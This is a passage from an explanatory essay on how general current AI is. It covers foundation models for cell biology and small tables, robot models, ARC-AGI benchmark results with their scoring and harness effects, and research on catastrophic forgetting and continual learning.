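Other groups reached similar results. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025) describes a simple method that beat the best deep-learning ones. *Systema* (2025) found that averages of the training data did about as well as established models on ten datasets. *Evaluating the Utilities of Foundation Models in Single‐Cell Data Analysis* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten foundation models with specialist methods on eight tasks and found that the foundation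 models had no consistent advantage.

The main reply is that the scoring may favor an average. If altered cells share some differences from normal ones, such as signs of stress, an average will score well without predicting anything specific to one gene. A 2026 review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, cites newer benchmarks with other measures on which foundation models do better, and describes the question as open.

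Newer models also train directly on experiments that alter cells. *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* (2025) tests one of these against scGPT, Geneformer and a no-change baseline. The no-change baseline is fairly easy to beat, and a model that beats it can still do worse than the training average. In July 2026, *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reported another win for a simple method on four datasets. It covered an easier kind of transfer, in which the treatment was already in the training data and only the group of cells was new.

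### Tables and forecasts

Foundation models have a better record with small tables. A table of 500 patients, with columns for age, blood pressure and outcome, is too small to train most neural networks from scratch, so analysts usually fit and tune a collection of decision trees for each new table. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) presents an alternative called TabPFN. It takes the whole table as input, including the known outcomes, and predicts the missing ones in a single pass. Its weights stay fixed, so this is in-context learning with table rows as the examples.

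TabPFN approximates a formula that *From keypoints to classifications*, a study of head posture, sets out:

p(y | x, D) ∝ ∫ p(y | x, φ) × p(D | φ) × p(φ) dφ

- D is the table of known cases, x is a new case, and y is its outcome.
- φ is a mechanism, one possible way in which the world could have produced the table.
- p(φ) is how probable that mechanism seemed before anyone looked at the table.
- p(D | φ) is how well it accounts for the known cases.
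- p(y | x, φ) is the prediction it makes for the new case.

As in Xie and colleagues' sum over concepts, the mechanisms that best fit the examples get the most weight. Suppose there are only two possible mechanisms, initially equally probable, in which a complication is caused by either high blood pressure or old age. Each mechanism is right about any given patient 90% of the time. The table has three patients, and the blood pressure mechanism fits all three while the age mechanism fits only one. Their likelihoods are 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 and 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009, so the blood pressure mechanism gets about 99% of the weight. For a young patient with high blood pressure, the combined prediction is an 89% chance of the complication.

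Realistic tables have far too many possible mechanisms to add up, so TabPFN's developers had a computer invent mechanisms at random and generate a synthetic table from each. They hid some outcomes in every table and trained the network to predict them from the rest. Because each table had a different mechanism, the network could reduce its error only by learning to work out mechanisms from data. Raventós and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained small models on enough different regression tasks.

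The network's structure also suits tables. As *Fast activity prediction of chemically modified siRNAs* explains, each entry first draws on the other entries in its row and then on the same column in other rows. The order of the patients therefore makes no difference, which is appropriate.

The default version of TabPFN avoids contamination because it trained only on synthetic tables and can't have memorized a real one. Its prior knowledge comes from the mechanisms its developers chose for generating those tables. If their random generator rarely produces the kind of pattern found in a real table, TabPFN will probably do badly on that table.

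*From keypoints to classifications* describes TabPFN as more accurate than standard tree methods and about as accurate as the best automated systems, which try and tune many methods, but much faster. The advantage may be smaller in medicine, where *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (2026) reports that older methods do equally well. TabPFN would still be useful to a clinic with no data scientist, because it doesn't need tuning for each table, as the older methods usually do.

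Dataset size is a firmer limit. *A systematic evaluation of in-context learning in large language models* (2026) compared methods for classifying antibodies, but left TabPFN out of a task with 813,878 training rows because its developers recommend far fewer. A successor, TabPFN-2.5, raised the recommended maximum to 50,000 rows in late 2025, still only about a sixteenth of that table. With plenty of data, a specialist model can learn the pattern directly, so pretraining helps less. Hernandez and colleagues found the same when they fine-tuned text models on Python.

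A forecaster can use the same method by turning a time series into a table. Each past day gets a row, with columns for the weekday, the month, the position in the sequence and the outcome, which is that day's sales. The outcomes for future days are left blank. In 2025, Shi Bin Hoo, one of TabPFN's developers, and colleagues reported that this approach competed well with models designed for forecasting, including Amazon's Chronos, which had been pretrained partly on real series.

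A fair test of any forecasting model should compare it with a simple rule, such as repeating last week's figures, and use dates after the model's pretraining data ended.

### Robots trained on robot data

In 2022, DeepMind built Gato, a single network that used the same weights, about 1.2 billion of them, to chat, caption images, play Atari games and stack blocks with a robot arm. On more than 450 of 604 simulated control tasks, it reached at least half of an expert's score. Gato learned those tasks by imitating the recorded behavior of other systems, most of them specialists. Its results showed that one network could hold many skills, but were much weaker evidence that it could learn new ones quickly.

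Later robot models started from language models that had already learned about objects and instructions. RT-2, which Google fine-tuned on robot demonstrations, was the first vision-language-action model, a type of model that turns a camera image and a written instruction into movements. According to Understanding Robots, the largest RT-2 had 55 billion weights and could send only one to three commands a second. Physical Intelligence's π0 has 3.3 billion weights and produces a second of movement in 73 milliseconds. Its smaller language model makes it faster but has less of the general knowledge that helps in an unfamiliar setting.

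These models can now work in some new places. In 2025, Physical Intelligence showed π0.5 cleaning kitchens and bedrooms in homes that weren't in its training data. New tasks have usually taken more work. An engineer interviewed in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* (2026) said that a person typically steers the robot through a task hundreds of times before a model can learn it. The four models in the first round of a warehouse-style picking test were also fine-tuned beforehand, and *Is Physical AI Ready?*, which announced the results, reported that they were still slower and less reliable than people.

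Two startups, Generalist and Skild, demonstrated models in August 2026 that could perform a task after a single human demonstration. Generalist's model also removed a sheet of paper covering a bowl to put a block inside, without being told to. Generalist's chief executive, Pete Florence, had wondered whether such flexibility came only from the underlying language model, but he told Understanding Robots that the new results pointed to the physical data. Generalist chose the demonstrations, so they're weaker evidence than an outside test. Moving a model to a different robot body is also still difficult, as Parada (2026) noted in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*.

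Google DeepMind tested its next model, Gemini Robotics 2.5, on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid robot called Apollo 2 took metal brackets out of bins of loose parts and placed them in trays in the order each car needed. It succeeded 96% of the time, according to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026). The chief executive of Apptronik, which makes Apollo 2, said the models had improved greatly in a few weeks of additional training and lost very little performance when they moved to the factory.

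A few weeks is quick for industrial robotics, and moving into a real factory is a substantial change of setting. But the 96% success rate doesn't measure how much the general pretraining contributed. Measuring that would require a comparison with a model trained from scratch on the same few weeks of data, or with a conventional sorting machine. If the rate applies to single brackets, a robot that handles 500 in a shift will also get about 20 wrong. In UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*, DeepMind's Kanishka Rao said the remaining gap in accuracy would be difficult to close, and Carolina Parada, its head of robotics, said developers have to choose between the highest accuracy in particular jobs and the ability to do many jobs.

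### General language models against robot specialists

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) compared the two types more directly on LIBERO, a set of simulated kitchen tasks for a robot arm. When language models controlled the arm directly, the best, Claude Mythos Preview, completed 5.5% of the tasks. MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model, scores 86% on this benchmark, according to Understanding Robots. The tasks were familiar to MolmoAct, while the language models had no comparable training, so the comparison is better evidence of how useful robot data is than of which model learns better.

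The researchers then let language models supervise MolmoAct. At each step, MolmoAct proposed a movement, which the language model could accept, change or replace. On the 40 standard tasks, every language model made MolmoAct's results worse. The researchers also created three new tasks in the same kitchens, all of which MolmoAct failed on its own. Several language models improved on those results, and Mythos Preview completed a significant share of the attempts. The specialist was far better at the tasks it had been trained on, but the general model was more useful when the task changed. However, the evidence for this advantage comes from only three tasks, all very similar to the old ones.

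GPT-6 Astra, released about two months later, narrowed the gap and briefly overtook specialist models on *RoboDojo* (2026). Understanding Robots reported that Astra was strong at tasks like arranging number tiles to make the largest possible number, while the specialists were strong at tasks like inserting tubes into a rack. General pretraining covers the value of digits very well, but it includes very little text on exactly how far to turn a wrist.

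Specialist models are also faster. Claude Opus 5 put a block in a paper-covered bowl, as Generalist's model had, but took seven minutes, compared with seven seconds for a specialist. Tests in simulation can hide this problem, because the simulator can be paused while a model generates its commands. Berman and colleagues paused theirs for the language models, and estimated that balancing a legged robot in real time would take about 83 commands a second, while the models could produce fewer than one.

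Artificial Analysis's humanoid test, in which GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, included nine models but no robot specialist. The test can rank general models, but it can't show that any of them would beat a model trained for dishwashers. The details Laurente-Ticong reported fit the pattern from RoboDojo. All nine models earned full marks for steering the robot around packages in a warehouse. When they succeeded in putting a box on a shelf, they pressed it between the robot's palms without closing its fingers.

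### Does transfer within one kind of data count?

General pretraining helped most in these domains when the pretraining data already contained the kind of relationship the new task depended on. Medical papers connect symptoms with diseases, and synthetic tables connect columns with outcomes, but collections of unaltered cells don't record what happens after someone switches a gene off. The amount of data seems to matter less, since TabPFN never trained on a real table, while single-cell models trained on tens of millions of real cells.

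TabPFN is the hardest case for a definition of AGI. It adapts in one pass, works on subjects from head posture to gene-silencing drugs, and can't have memorized the answers. It should score well on Chollet's formula if the scope includes only prediction from small tables. But it would score close to zero on Hendrycks and colleagues' list of abilities, because it can't follow an instruction, hold a conversation or explain a prediction.

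Language models also began with a single kind of data, but people can express far more tasks in text than in tables. A legal question, a proof and a robot-control program are all text, which is how a model built mainly around language could control a humanoid robot. Transfer within one kind of data therefore counts toward generality to the extent that people can express different tasks in it. By that standard, TabPFN is good evidence that training on enough invented problems can produce a general method of learning, but weak evidence that any existing system has general intelligence.

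A language model could also pass tabular data to TabPFN and control of a robot arm to MolmoAct, and the combined system would cover more than any of its parts. This would fit the view of Goldfeder and colleagues, who expect specialization to win. The language model would still have to determine when to rely on the specialist, which was difficult in the LIBERO test. Mythos Preview did worse than two older Claude models on the standard tasks because it too often overrode MolmoAct when MolmoAct would have succeeded on its own.

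## Testing on puzzles made to be new: the ARC-AGI series

A language model that controls a robot can draw on what people have written about kitchens, tools and code. The ARC-AGI tests try to remove that advantage with puzzles that need no language or facts and that each have their own rule. François Chollet published the first version in 2019, alongside his definition of intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he founded with Mike Knoop, has since released two more versions. Models have gone from scoring almost nothing to nearly full marks on all three, and took about six months to do so on the newest.

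### A grid puzzle

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 share a format, which Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) describe in *ARC Prize 2025*. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three, with an input and an output in each pair. The solver has to work out the rule that turns inputs into outputs and apply it to a new input. Here is an invented example:

- **Pair 1.** The input has a hollow red box and one loose blue cell. In the output, the box is full of blue.
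- **Pair 2.** The input has a hollow green box and one loose yellow cell. In the output, the box is full of yellow.
- **Pair 3.** The input has a large box, a small box and one loose pink cell. In the output, the large box is full of pink and the small one is still empty.

The test input has three boxes and a loose orange cell. The rule "fill every box" matches the first two example pairs but not the third, so the solver should fill only the largest box with orange. Solving the puzzle requires what Chollet calls core knowledge, such as seeing a box as an object, telling inside from outside and comparing sizes. Children usually have this knowledge before they are four.

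To limit contamination, the foundation keeps its main test tasks hidden. It tests companies' models on a "semi-private" set through their online interfaces, which carries some risk of leaks, and keeps a fully private set for its competitions.

Two people who tried the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks scored 97% and 98%. ARC-AGI-2 tasks take people about 300 seconds on average, ten times as long as ARC-AGI-1 tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation describes them as 100% solvable by humans, but *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a LessWrong post, points out that this means two or more people solved at least part of each task. Its author knows of nobody who has solved the whole semi-private set.

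### From GPT-3 to near saturation

GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020, and GPT-4o scored only 5% in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). A program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations had scored about 20% in a 2020 contest. Few-shot prompting had worked well for GPT-3 on language tasks but was nearly useless on puzzles with new rules.

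Test-time training changed this in 2024. The version that Akyürek and colleagues described that year works like this:

1. Fine-tune a language model on many grid puzzles, so that it knows the format.
2. Take the solved pairs from the task at hand. Hide the output of one pair and use the other pairs as examples, which makes a small practice task. Three pairs give three practice tasks.
3. Rotate and mirror each practice task. With eight orientations, three tasks become 24, and swapping colours gives many more.
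4. Train a low-rank correction to the model's weights on these practice tasks.
5. Have the adapted model solve the real test input in several orientations, turn the answers back, and choose the most common one.
6. Discard the correction and start again with the next puzzle.

Test-time training reached 53.5% on the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks in the foundation's 2024 competition. The model adapts to each rule from about three examples, but that count excludes the puzzles it was trained on beforehand.

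In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on the semi-private tasks within a $10,000 computing limit, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. Chollet called this a surprising and important advance in adapting to new tasks (announcement reproduced in Willison, 2024). He also disclosed that OpenAI had trained this o3 on the public training tasks. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* reports that the version OpenAI later released scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium effort, but no more than 3% on ARC-AGI-2 at either setting. o3 could find new rules, but this ability didn't extend to puzzles that combined several of them.

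The 2025 competition used ARC-AGI-2 and drew 1,455 teams. A team from NVIDIA won with a score of 24% at $0.20 per task. It used a model with 4 billion weights, many computer-generated puzzles and test-time training. One of the prize-winning papers described CompressARC, a far smaller system with 76,000 weights and no pretraining. CompressARC trains from scratch on each puzzle for about 20 minutes on one graphics card, and solves 20% of ARC-AGI-1's evaluation tasks. Since a system that can do nothing else can solve a fair number of these puzzles, a moderate score is weak evidence of general ability.

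By November 2026, GPT-6.2 had scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. Some of this progress probably came from practice on similar puzzles. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt showed colours only as numbers and didn't mention ARC. The model's reasoning still used ARC's colour code, with phrases such as "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". Chollet and colleagues conclude that its training data contained a lot of ARC material, but they can't tell how much that helped or whether it was deliberate.

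Hidden tasks give little protection against this kind of practice, because a developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning millions of times.

### Games without instructions

The foundation responded with ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small games, of which 25 are public, 55 semi-private and 55 fully private. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts. A model learns from the prompt that it is playing a game and should win, but not how the game works or what counts as winning.

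In the public game cd82, for example, the player has to discover that one key turns a bucket and another dips it in paint, and that the aim is to reproduce a pattern shown in the corner of the screen. The first level of each game is an easy introduction. Later levels add mechanics and combine them with earlier ones.

The designers banned letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go" from the games. They considered two games too similar if they found a single program that could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions put together. They also made the private games harder than the public ones and gave them mostly different mechanics, so that practice on the public set would help less than it had with the grid puzzles.

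### How the scoring works

A model's score depends on how many actions it needs to finish each level, compared with people who are also playing for the first time:

level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

h is the human baseline for the level, and a is the number of actions the model took. Because the ratio h/a is squared, a model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, not 50%. An unfinished level scores zero. The formula printed in the paper applies the 1.15 limit before squaring, which would allow a score of 1.32, but the paper's text and ARC Prize's documentation give 1.15 as the maximum.

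A game's score is an average of its level scores in which level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. Suppose a model plays a game with five levels:

| Level (and weight) | Human baseline | Model's actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 16 | 1.15 (the uncapped score would be 1.56) |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 50 | Did not finish | 0 |

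The weighted scores add up to 6.61 (1.00 + 2.30 + 0.75 + 2.56) and the weights to 15, so the model gets 44% for the game. Even with perfect play on the first four levels, it couldn't have scored more than 10/15, or 66.7%, because a game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels finished. The total score is the average over all games.

Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason for any length of time between them. Official runs stop when a model has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level.

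Accounts of the human baseline differ because the foundation changed it. At the March launch, the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) dates the switch to the median player on each level to April 14, when the maximum level score also rose from 1.00 to 1.15. The median counts only players who finished the level, and if their number is even, it is the slower of the middle two.

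ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that one lucky early choice could set an unfairly strict baseline and one weak level could spoil an otherwise excellent run. The changes raised scores by about half a percentage point, far too little to explain what happened later in the year.

Under the new maximum, very efficient levels can make up for a weaker one, so the foundation isn't quite right that a score of 100% means the model matched the median on every level. In the five-level game, a model that scored 1.15 on each of the first four levels could use almost 20% more actions than the baseline on the last level and still get 100%.

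### From under 1% to 100%

All the scores below are for the semi-private games, and they depend heavily on the harness. The foundation's Standard harness carries forward only the notes a model writes, while the Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning and summarises long histories.

| 2026 | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Standard |
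| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | Standard |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | Standard |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | The official one, before ARC Prize reported two |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | Not stated |

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* accepts results from either harness, and the foundation's results table doesn't show which one was used for GPT-6.2's perfect score. It was probably the Provider Adapter, given the size of the gap for GPT-6 Astra.

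The early failures are informative because ARC Prize could compare the models' moves with their stated reasoning. Its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* covers 160 runs and describes three common problems. Most often, a model identified what an action did but not what it was for. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth move that one key turned the bucket, and by its sixth it had identified the paint, but it never combined the two into a plan.

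Models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 treated one game as Breakout, in which a player bounces a ball to destroy bricks, but it was about combinations of keys. Knowledge from pretraining interfered here, much as the usual meanings of labels do when a prompt reverses them.

Finishing one level was poor evidence that a model had learned the game. Opus 4.7 beat the first level of ka59 in 37 actions on the mistaken assumption that a click teleported its character. The next level required it to match shapes and push them, but it kept clicking on the targets.

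ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that in July, Opus 5 finished five public games that no model had beaten before. It also wrote equations for reflections, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September, GPT-6 Astra developed a fuller shorthand. One of its plans was "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered list of changes to two coloured mechanisms. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes such notes as compact models of each game's rules. Opus 4.7 had failed to form such a model with the bucket and the paint.

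### Why the two harnesses gave such different scores

OpenAI had found the likely explanation before it released Astra. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders examined the low scores of GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so before each move the model had to work out the game again from a record of past moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. One frame has 4,096 cells, so the history could hold at most about 42 frames, and some games take hundreds of moves.

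Bigio and Sanders kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with "compaction", in which the model summarises the history when it gets too long. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. This doesn't show that Sol was better than Opus 5, because Opus 5 scored its 30.16% on the harder semi-private games.

The Provider Adapter applies the same two settings to Astra. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter and 35.2% in the Standard harness. There should be little private reasoning to preserve at that effort level, so better handling of history probably accounts for much of the gain. Across runs in which both harnesses solved a game, the adapter also used 49% fewer tokens.

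For comparing Astra with people, 99.9% is the better figure, because the human players remembered their thinking from one move to the next. A person who lost every thought after each move and had only a few notes would also play badly. The foundation uses the Standard harness for a different purpose, to compare companies' models under identical conditions. It also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way.

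Astra's 62.7% is the better score for comparing it with earlier models, because it came from the Standard harness, as did Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which came from a different harness. The increase from 7.8% to 62.7% is still enormous.

In a July statement reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet ruled out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that any customer can use. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies makes comparisons less equal, and asked for the settings and costs to be reported clearly.

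Researchers at Duke University found good evidence for the distinction when they built a harness around a few of the public games. The harness raised Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game from zero to 97.1%, but on another game the model scored zero with or without it. The harness had supplied a strategy for certain kinds of game, and the model couldn't find one for the rest.

Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* later reported that score for Opus 5 with a general tool for building agents, and TNW says the same model completed every level with a harness from Nvidia. If neither harness contains advice about the games, Opus 5 was already able to learn them in July, and much of the later improvement came from better memory and tools around the models.

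### Actions and dollars

Astra, run at maximum effort in the Provider Adapter, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. So it learned these games from less experience than a typical successful player did.

The baseline is a median that leaves out people who got stuck, so it is more demanding than a median of everyone who played. The foundation's public table lists 342 attempts at the public games, and people finished the whole game in 145 (42%). Everyone who tried r11l finished it, but only two of the 14 people who tried bp35 did. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% under the current rules. A model that scores 100% is therefore well above the average member of the public on these games.

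Astra, however, costs about ten times as much as human testers per finished game. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. The foundation paid its testers at least $115 for a session in which they tried about nine games, or roughly $13 per attempt before bonuses. If people finish 42% of games, each finished game costs about $35, including the $5 bonus.

ARC Prize also calculates that the electricity for a player's brain would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game. This comparison is less useful because the price of using a model also covers chips, staff and profit. The price of a given score is also likely to fall. Astra's success shows that a model can need little experience with a new game, but Astra used a lot of computation, which buyers must pay for and Chollet's formula leaves out.

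### Did the models practise on similar games?

The foundation warns that developers could also train models on computer-generated games that resemble ARC-AGI-3. Outsiders can't check whether Astra was trained this way, because its training data aren't public. The semi-private games have also passed through companies' servers since March. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper defines beating the benchmark as matching people across all the private games, including the 55 that the foundation reserves for its competition.

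The scores of other models can be read either way. In November, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2's grids but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3's games. GPT-5.6 had scored 92.5% on the grids and 7.78% on the games. A broad ability to find new rules should have carried over at least partly to the games, so the gap supports the suspicion that developers had trained heavily on grids. Developers whose models now do well on the games may likewise have trained heavily on games. But GPT-5.6's low score came partly from a harness that made it forget, and weaker models may be worse at keeping track of long games.

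Practice on similar games also seems unlikely to fully explain the results. The designers made the private games different from the public ones and from one another, and in its notes, Astra tracked mechanisms specific to the game it was playing. Better evidence would come from the same models' first attempts at a new set of games, made after their training and in a different format.

Only certain models and their harnesses have adapted quickly to these games, which also limits what the results show about foundation models in general. Leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have scored above 96%, but xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 10.05% in September and Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 0.42% in October.

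### How much the games leave out

In *momom2's Shortform*, momom2 made an early criticism that the scoring guaranteed a wide gap between people and machines, because the foundation selected games that some people could solve, used the successful players as the baseline and heavily penalised anything worse. This is a fair reason to distrust the March comparison of 100% for humans with under 1% for AI, since the average tester wouldn't have scored 100% either. The objection is weaker for scores since September, because models have now met the standard that supposedly favoured people, though the cap on scores still hides how far a model exceeds that standard.

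A more lasting problem is that the games are simpler than the real world. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, every game has a definite end, and the player can think for as long as necessary. In office work, by contrast, goals are often vague, and colleagues change their minds partway through. ARC Prize says the test has a tightly bounded scope and doesn't represent the real world's complexity.

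Results from ordinary work suggest that this matters. GPT-6.2 Astra got a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, but it scored 53 on Artificial Analysis's coding index, the same as GPT-6 Astra. Users also complained that it stopped during long tasks to ask strange questions and repeated steps in loops, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). These complaints are weak evidence of how often the model fails. The coding scores are stronger evidence that a model can get better at learning unfamiliar games without getting better at paid work such as coding.

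The foundation calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalization but says it isn't claiming that the model is AGI, and Knoop wrote that there isn't enough evidence for that claim. This seems right. In six months, models went from failing at almost every game to learning the games in fewer moves than most people, which is about as direct as evidence of progress gets. Showing that a model is AGI would require the same speed of learning across a far wider range of tasks.

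### What Chollet predicted

The result came sooner than the test's makers had expected. In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues wrote that progress toward solving the grid puzzles efficiently depended on fundamental science and new ideas. They described machines that adapt efficiently enough to produce major innovations as "firmly within the realm of science fiction". The foundation also expected that models might eventually finish the new games but would need many more actions than people.

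The forecast about actions was wrong. In its September post, which Chollet reviewed, the foundation reported an almost all-or-nothing pattern, in which a leading model generally plays about as efficiently as a person once it figures out how a game works. This is evidence against the view that language models need enormous amounts of experience to learn, at least after pretraining.

Chollet had proposed a broader test in December 2024. He said AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. No single score can show that this condition has been met. The foundation is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of whether AI can improve itself, but most people would find those hard too, so they couldn't show whether his condition holds. Loading a dishwasher would be a better test, since few people need training for it and language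 models almost always failed at it in Artificial Analysis's humanoid test.

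## Checking whether what was learned lasts

GPT-6 Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games without changing its weights, so it would start its next session without that knowledge unless someone gave it its notes again. A person who came back to a game a week later would still remember some of it. A model that adapts only within a session has therefore learned less than a person would, even if it played better at the time.

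Developers can make learning last by changing the model's weights, which risks damaging what it could already do. They can also store the new knowledge outside the model, which helps only if the model later retrieves the right information and uses it well.

### Why new training can erase old skills

Catastrophic forgetting is the sudden loss of old skills when a neural network trains on something new. Researchers first saw it in tiny networks over 35 years ago, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, and it still affects large language models. It happens because a network stores many skills in the same weights, and training on new data adjusts those weights only to reduce the error on that data.

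A network with two weights is enough to show the problem:

prediction = w₁ × x₁ + w₂ × x₂

In task A, the inputs are 1 and 1 and the right answer is 2. In task B, the inputs are 1 and 0 and the right answer is 3. Suppose the network has learned task A with both weights equal to 1. Training on task B alone raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ unchanged, because w₂ has no effect when x₂ is 0. The network now answers task B correctly but gives 4 for task A.

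The model had enough capacity for both tasks, since weights of 3 and −1 give the right answer to each. The table compares ways of learning task B.

| Method | Weights | Task A (answer 2) | Task B (answer 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on B alone | 3, 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Replay A while training on B | 3, −1 | 2 | 3 |
| Penalise changes to weights that A uses | 2, 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Add separate weights for B | 1, 1 for A; 3, 1 for B | 2 | 3 |

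Replay mixes old examples with the new ones. It works well here, but it requires the old data, which a company that downloads an open model usually doesn't have.

The third method protects the weights that matter most to the old task. Elastic weight consolidation, a well-known version from 2017, penalizes changes to every weight, but more heavily for weights that matter more. In the example, both weights matter equally to task A, so if the penalty is the square of each change, the network stops halfway and gets both tasks wrong by 1. The conflict between tasks is usually milder in large networks because they have many weights that a given skill barely uses.

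Separate add-on weights, such as a low-rank correction for each task, leave the original weights unchanged. But the system then needs a way to choose the right add-on for each input, and what the model learns in one add-on doesn't improve the others. Saving notes and searching documents also avoid overwriting weights.

The training method makes a large difference to how much a model forgets. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues taught a language model new facts and then retested it on older factual questions. Its score on the older questions fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, 71% after low-rank adaptation, and 11% when training changed only the memory entries most specific to the new facts.

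Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, citing the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backprop. The algorithm keeps resetting a few of a network's little-used units, but this mainly solves a different problem from forgetting, in which the network gradually loses its ability to learn anything new.

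### Letting a language model update itself

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), by Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, introduced SEAL, a method in which a model reads a passage, writes its own training material about it, such as a list of implications, and fine-tunes on that material. Reinforcement learning trains the model to write material that leads to better answers. On questions asked without the passage, the model got 47.0% right, compared with 33.5% after fine-tuning on the passage alone. But as it took in one passage after another, it did worse on questions about the earlier ones.

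Nested learning, which Behrouz and colleagues at Google proposed in 2025, updates different parts of a model at different speeds. The fast parts take in the current text, while the slow parts change gradually. This resembles a theory of the brain in which the hippocampus stores new memories quickly and the neocortex adjusts slowly. The Google team tested its design on models with around a billion weights, far smaller than the leading models.

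The kind of training also affects forgetting. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers. At equal performance on a new task, models trained with reinforcement learning kept more of their old skills. Forgetting closely tracked how far training had shifted the model's answer probabilities on the new task.

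Suppose that before training, a model could phrase a correct solution in two ways, and gives the first a probability of 30% and the second 1%. Supervised examples that all use the second phrasing force a large shift. Reinforcement learning mostly strengthens the first, because the model produces it far more often. When the researchers built supervised examples that required the smallest possible shift, models trained on them forgot even less than models trained with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning's advantage therefore comes from staying close to the original model. The drawback is that it can't reward a solution that the model never produces, as Qu's experiment with digit strings showed.

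### How to test for lasting learning

A tester can measure lasting learning in four steps:

1. Give the model a series of tasks with a shared structure that it couldn't have known beforehand, and give it feedback after each one.
2. Run the same series again, but wipe the model's memory between tasks. The difference between the two scores is the gain from experience.
3. Change part of the structure midway, to see whether the model can drop outdated beliefs and keep the rest.
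4. Return to the first tasks at the end, preferably after a break and some unrelated work, and compare the scores with those from when the model first learned them.

Without the second step, a strong model can be mistaken for a good learner. A model that scores 80% on every task has shown no learning, while one that rises from 30% to 60% may have learned a lot. Without the fourth step, a model that remembers only its latest task can look as good as one that remembers them all.

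Two newer benchmarks also compare runs with and without earlier experience. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) has five series of 100 subtasks and lets an agent revise a library of skills after each subtask. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) makes this comparison in machine learning research, measuring how earlier projects change an agent's starting point, experiments and final results on later ones.

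### Continual Learning Bench

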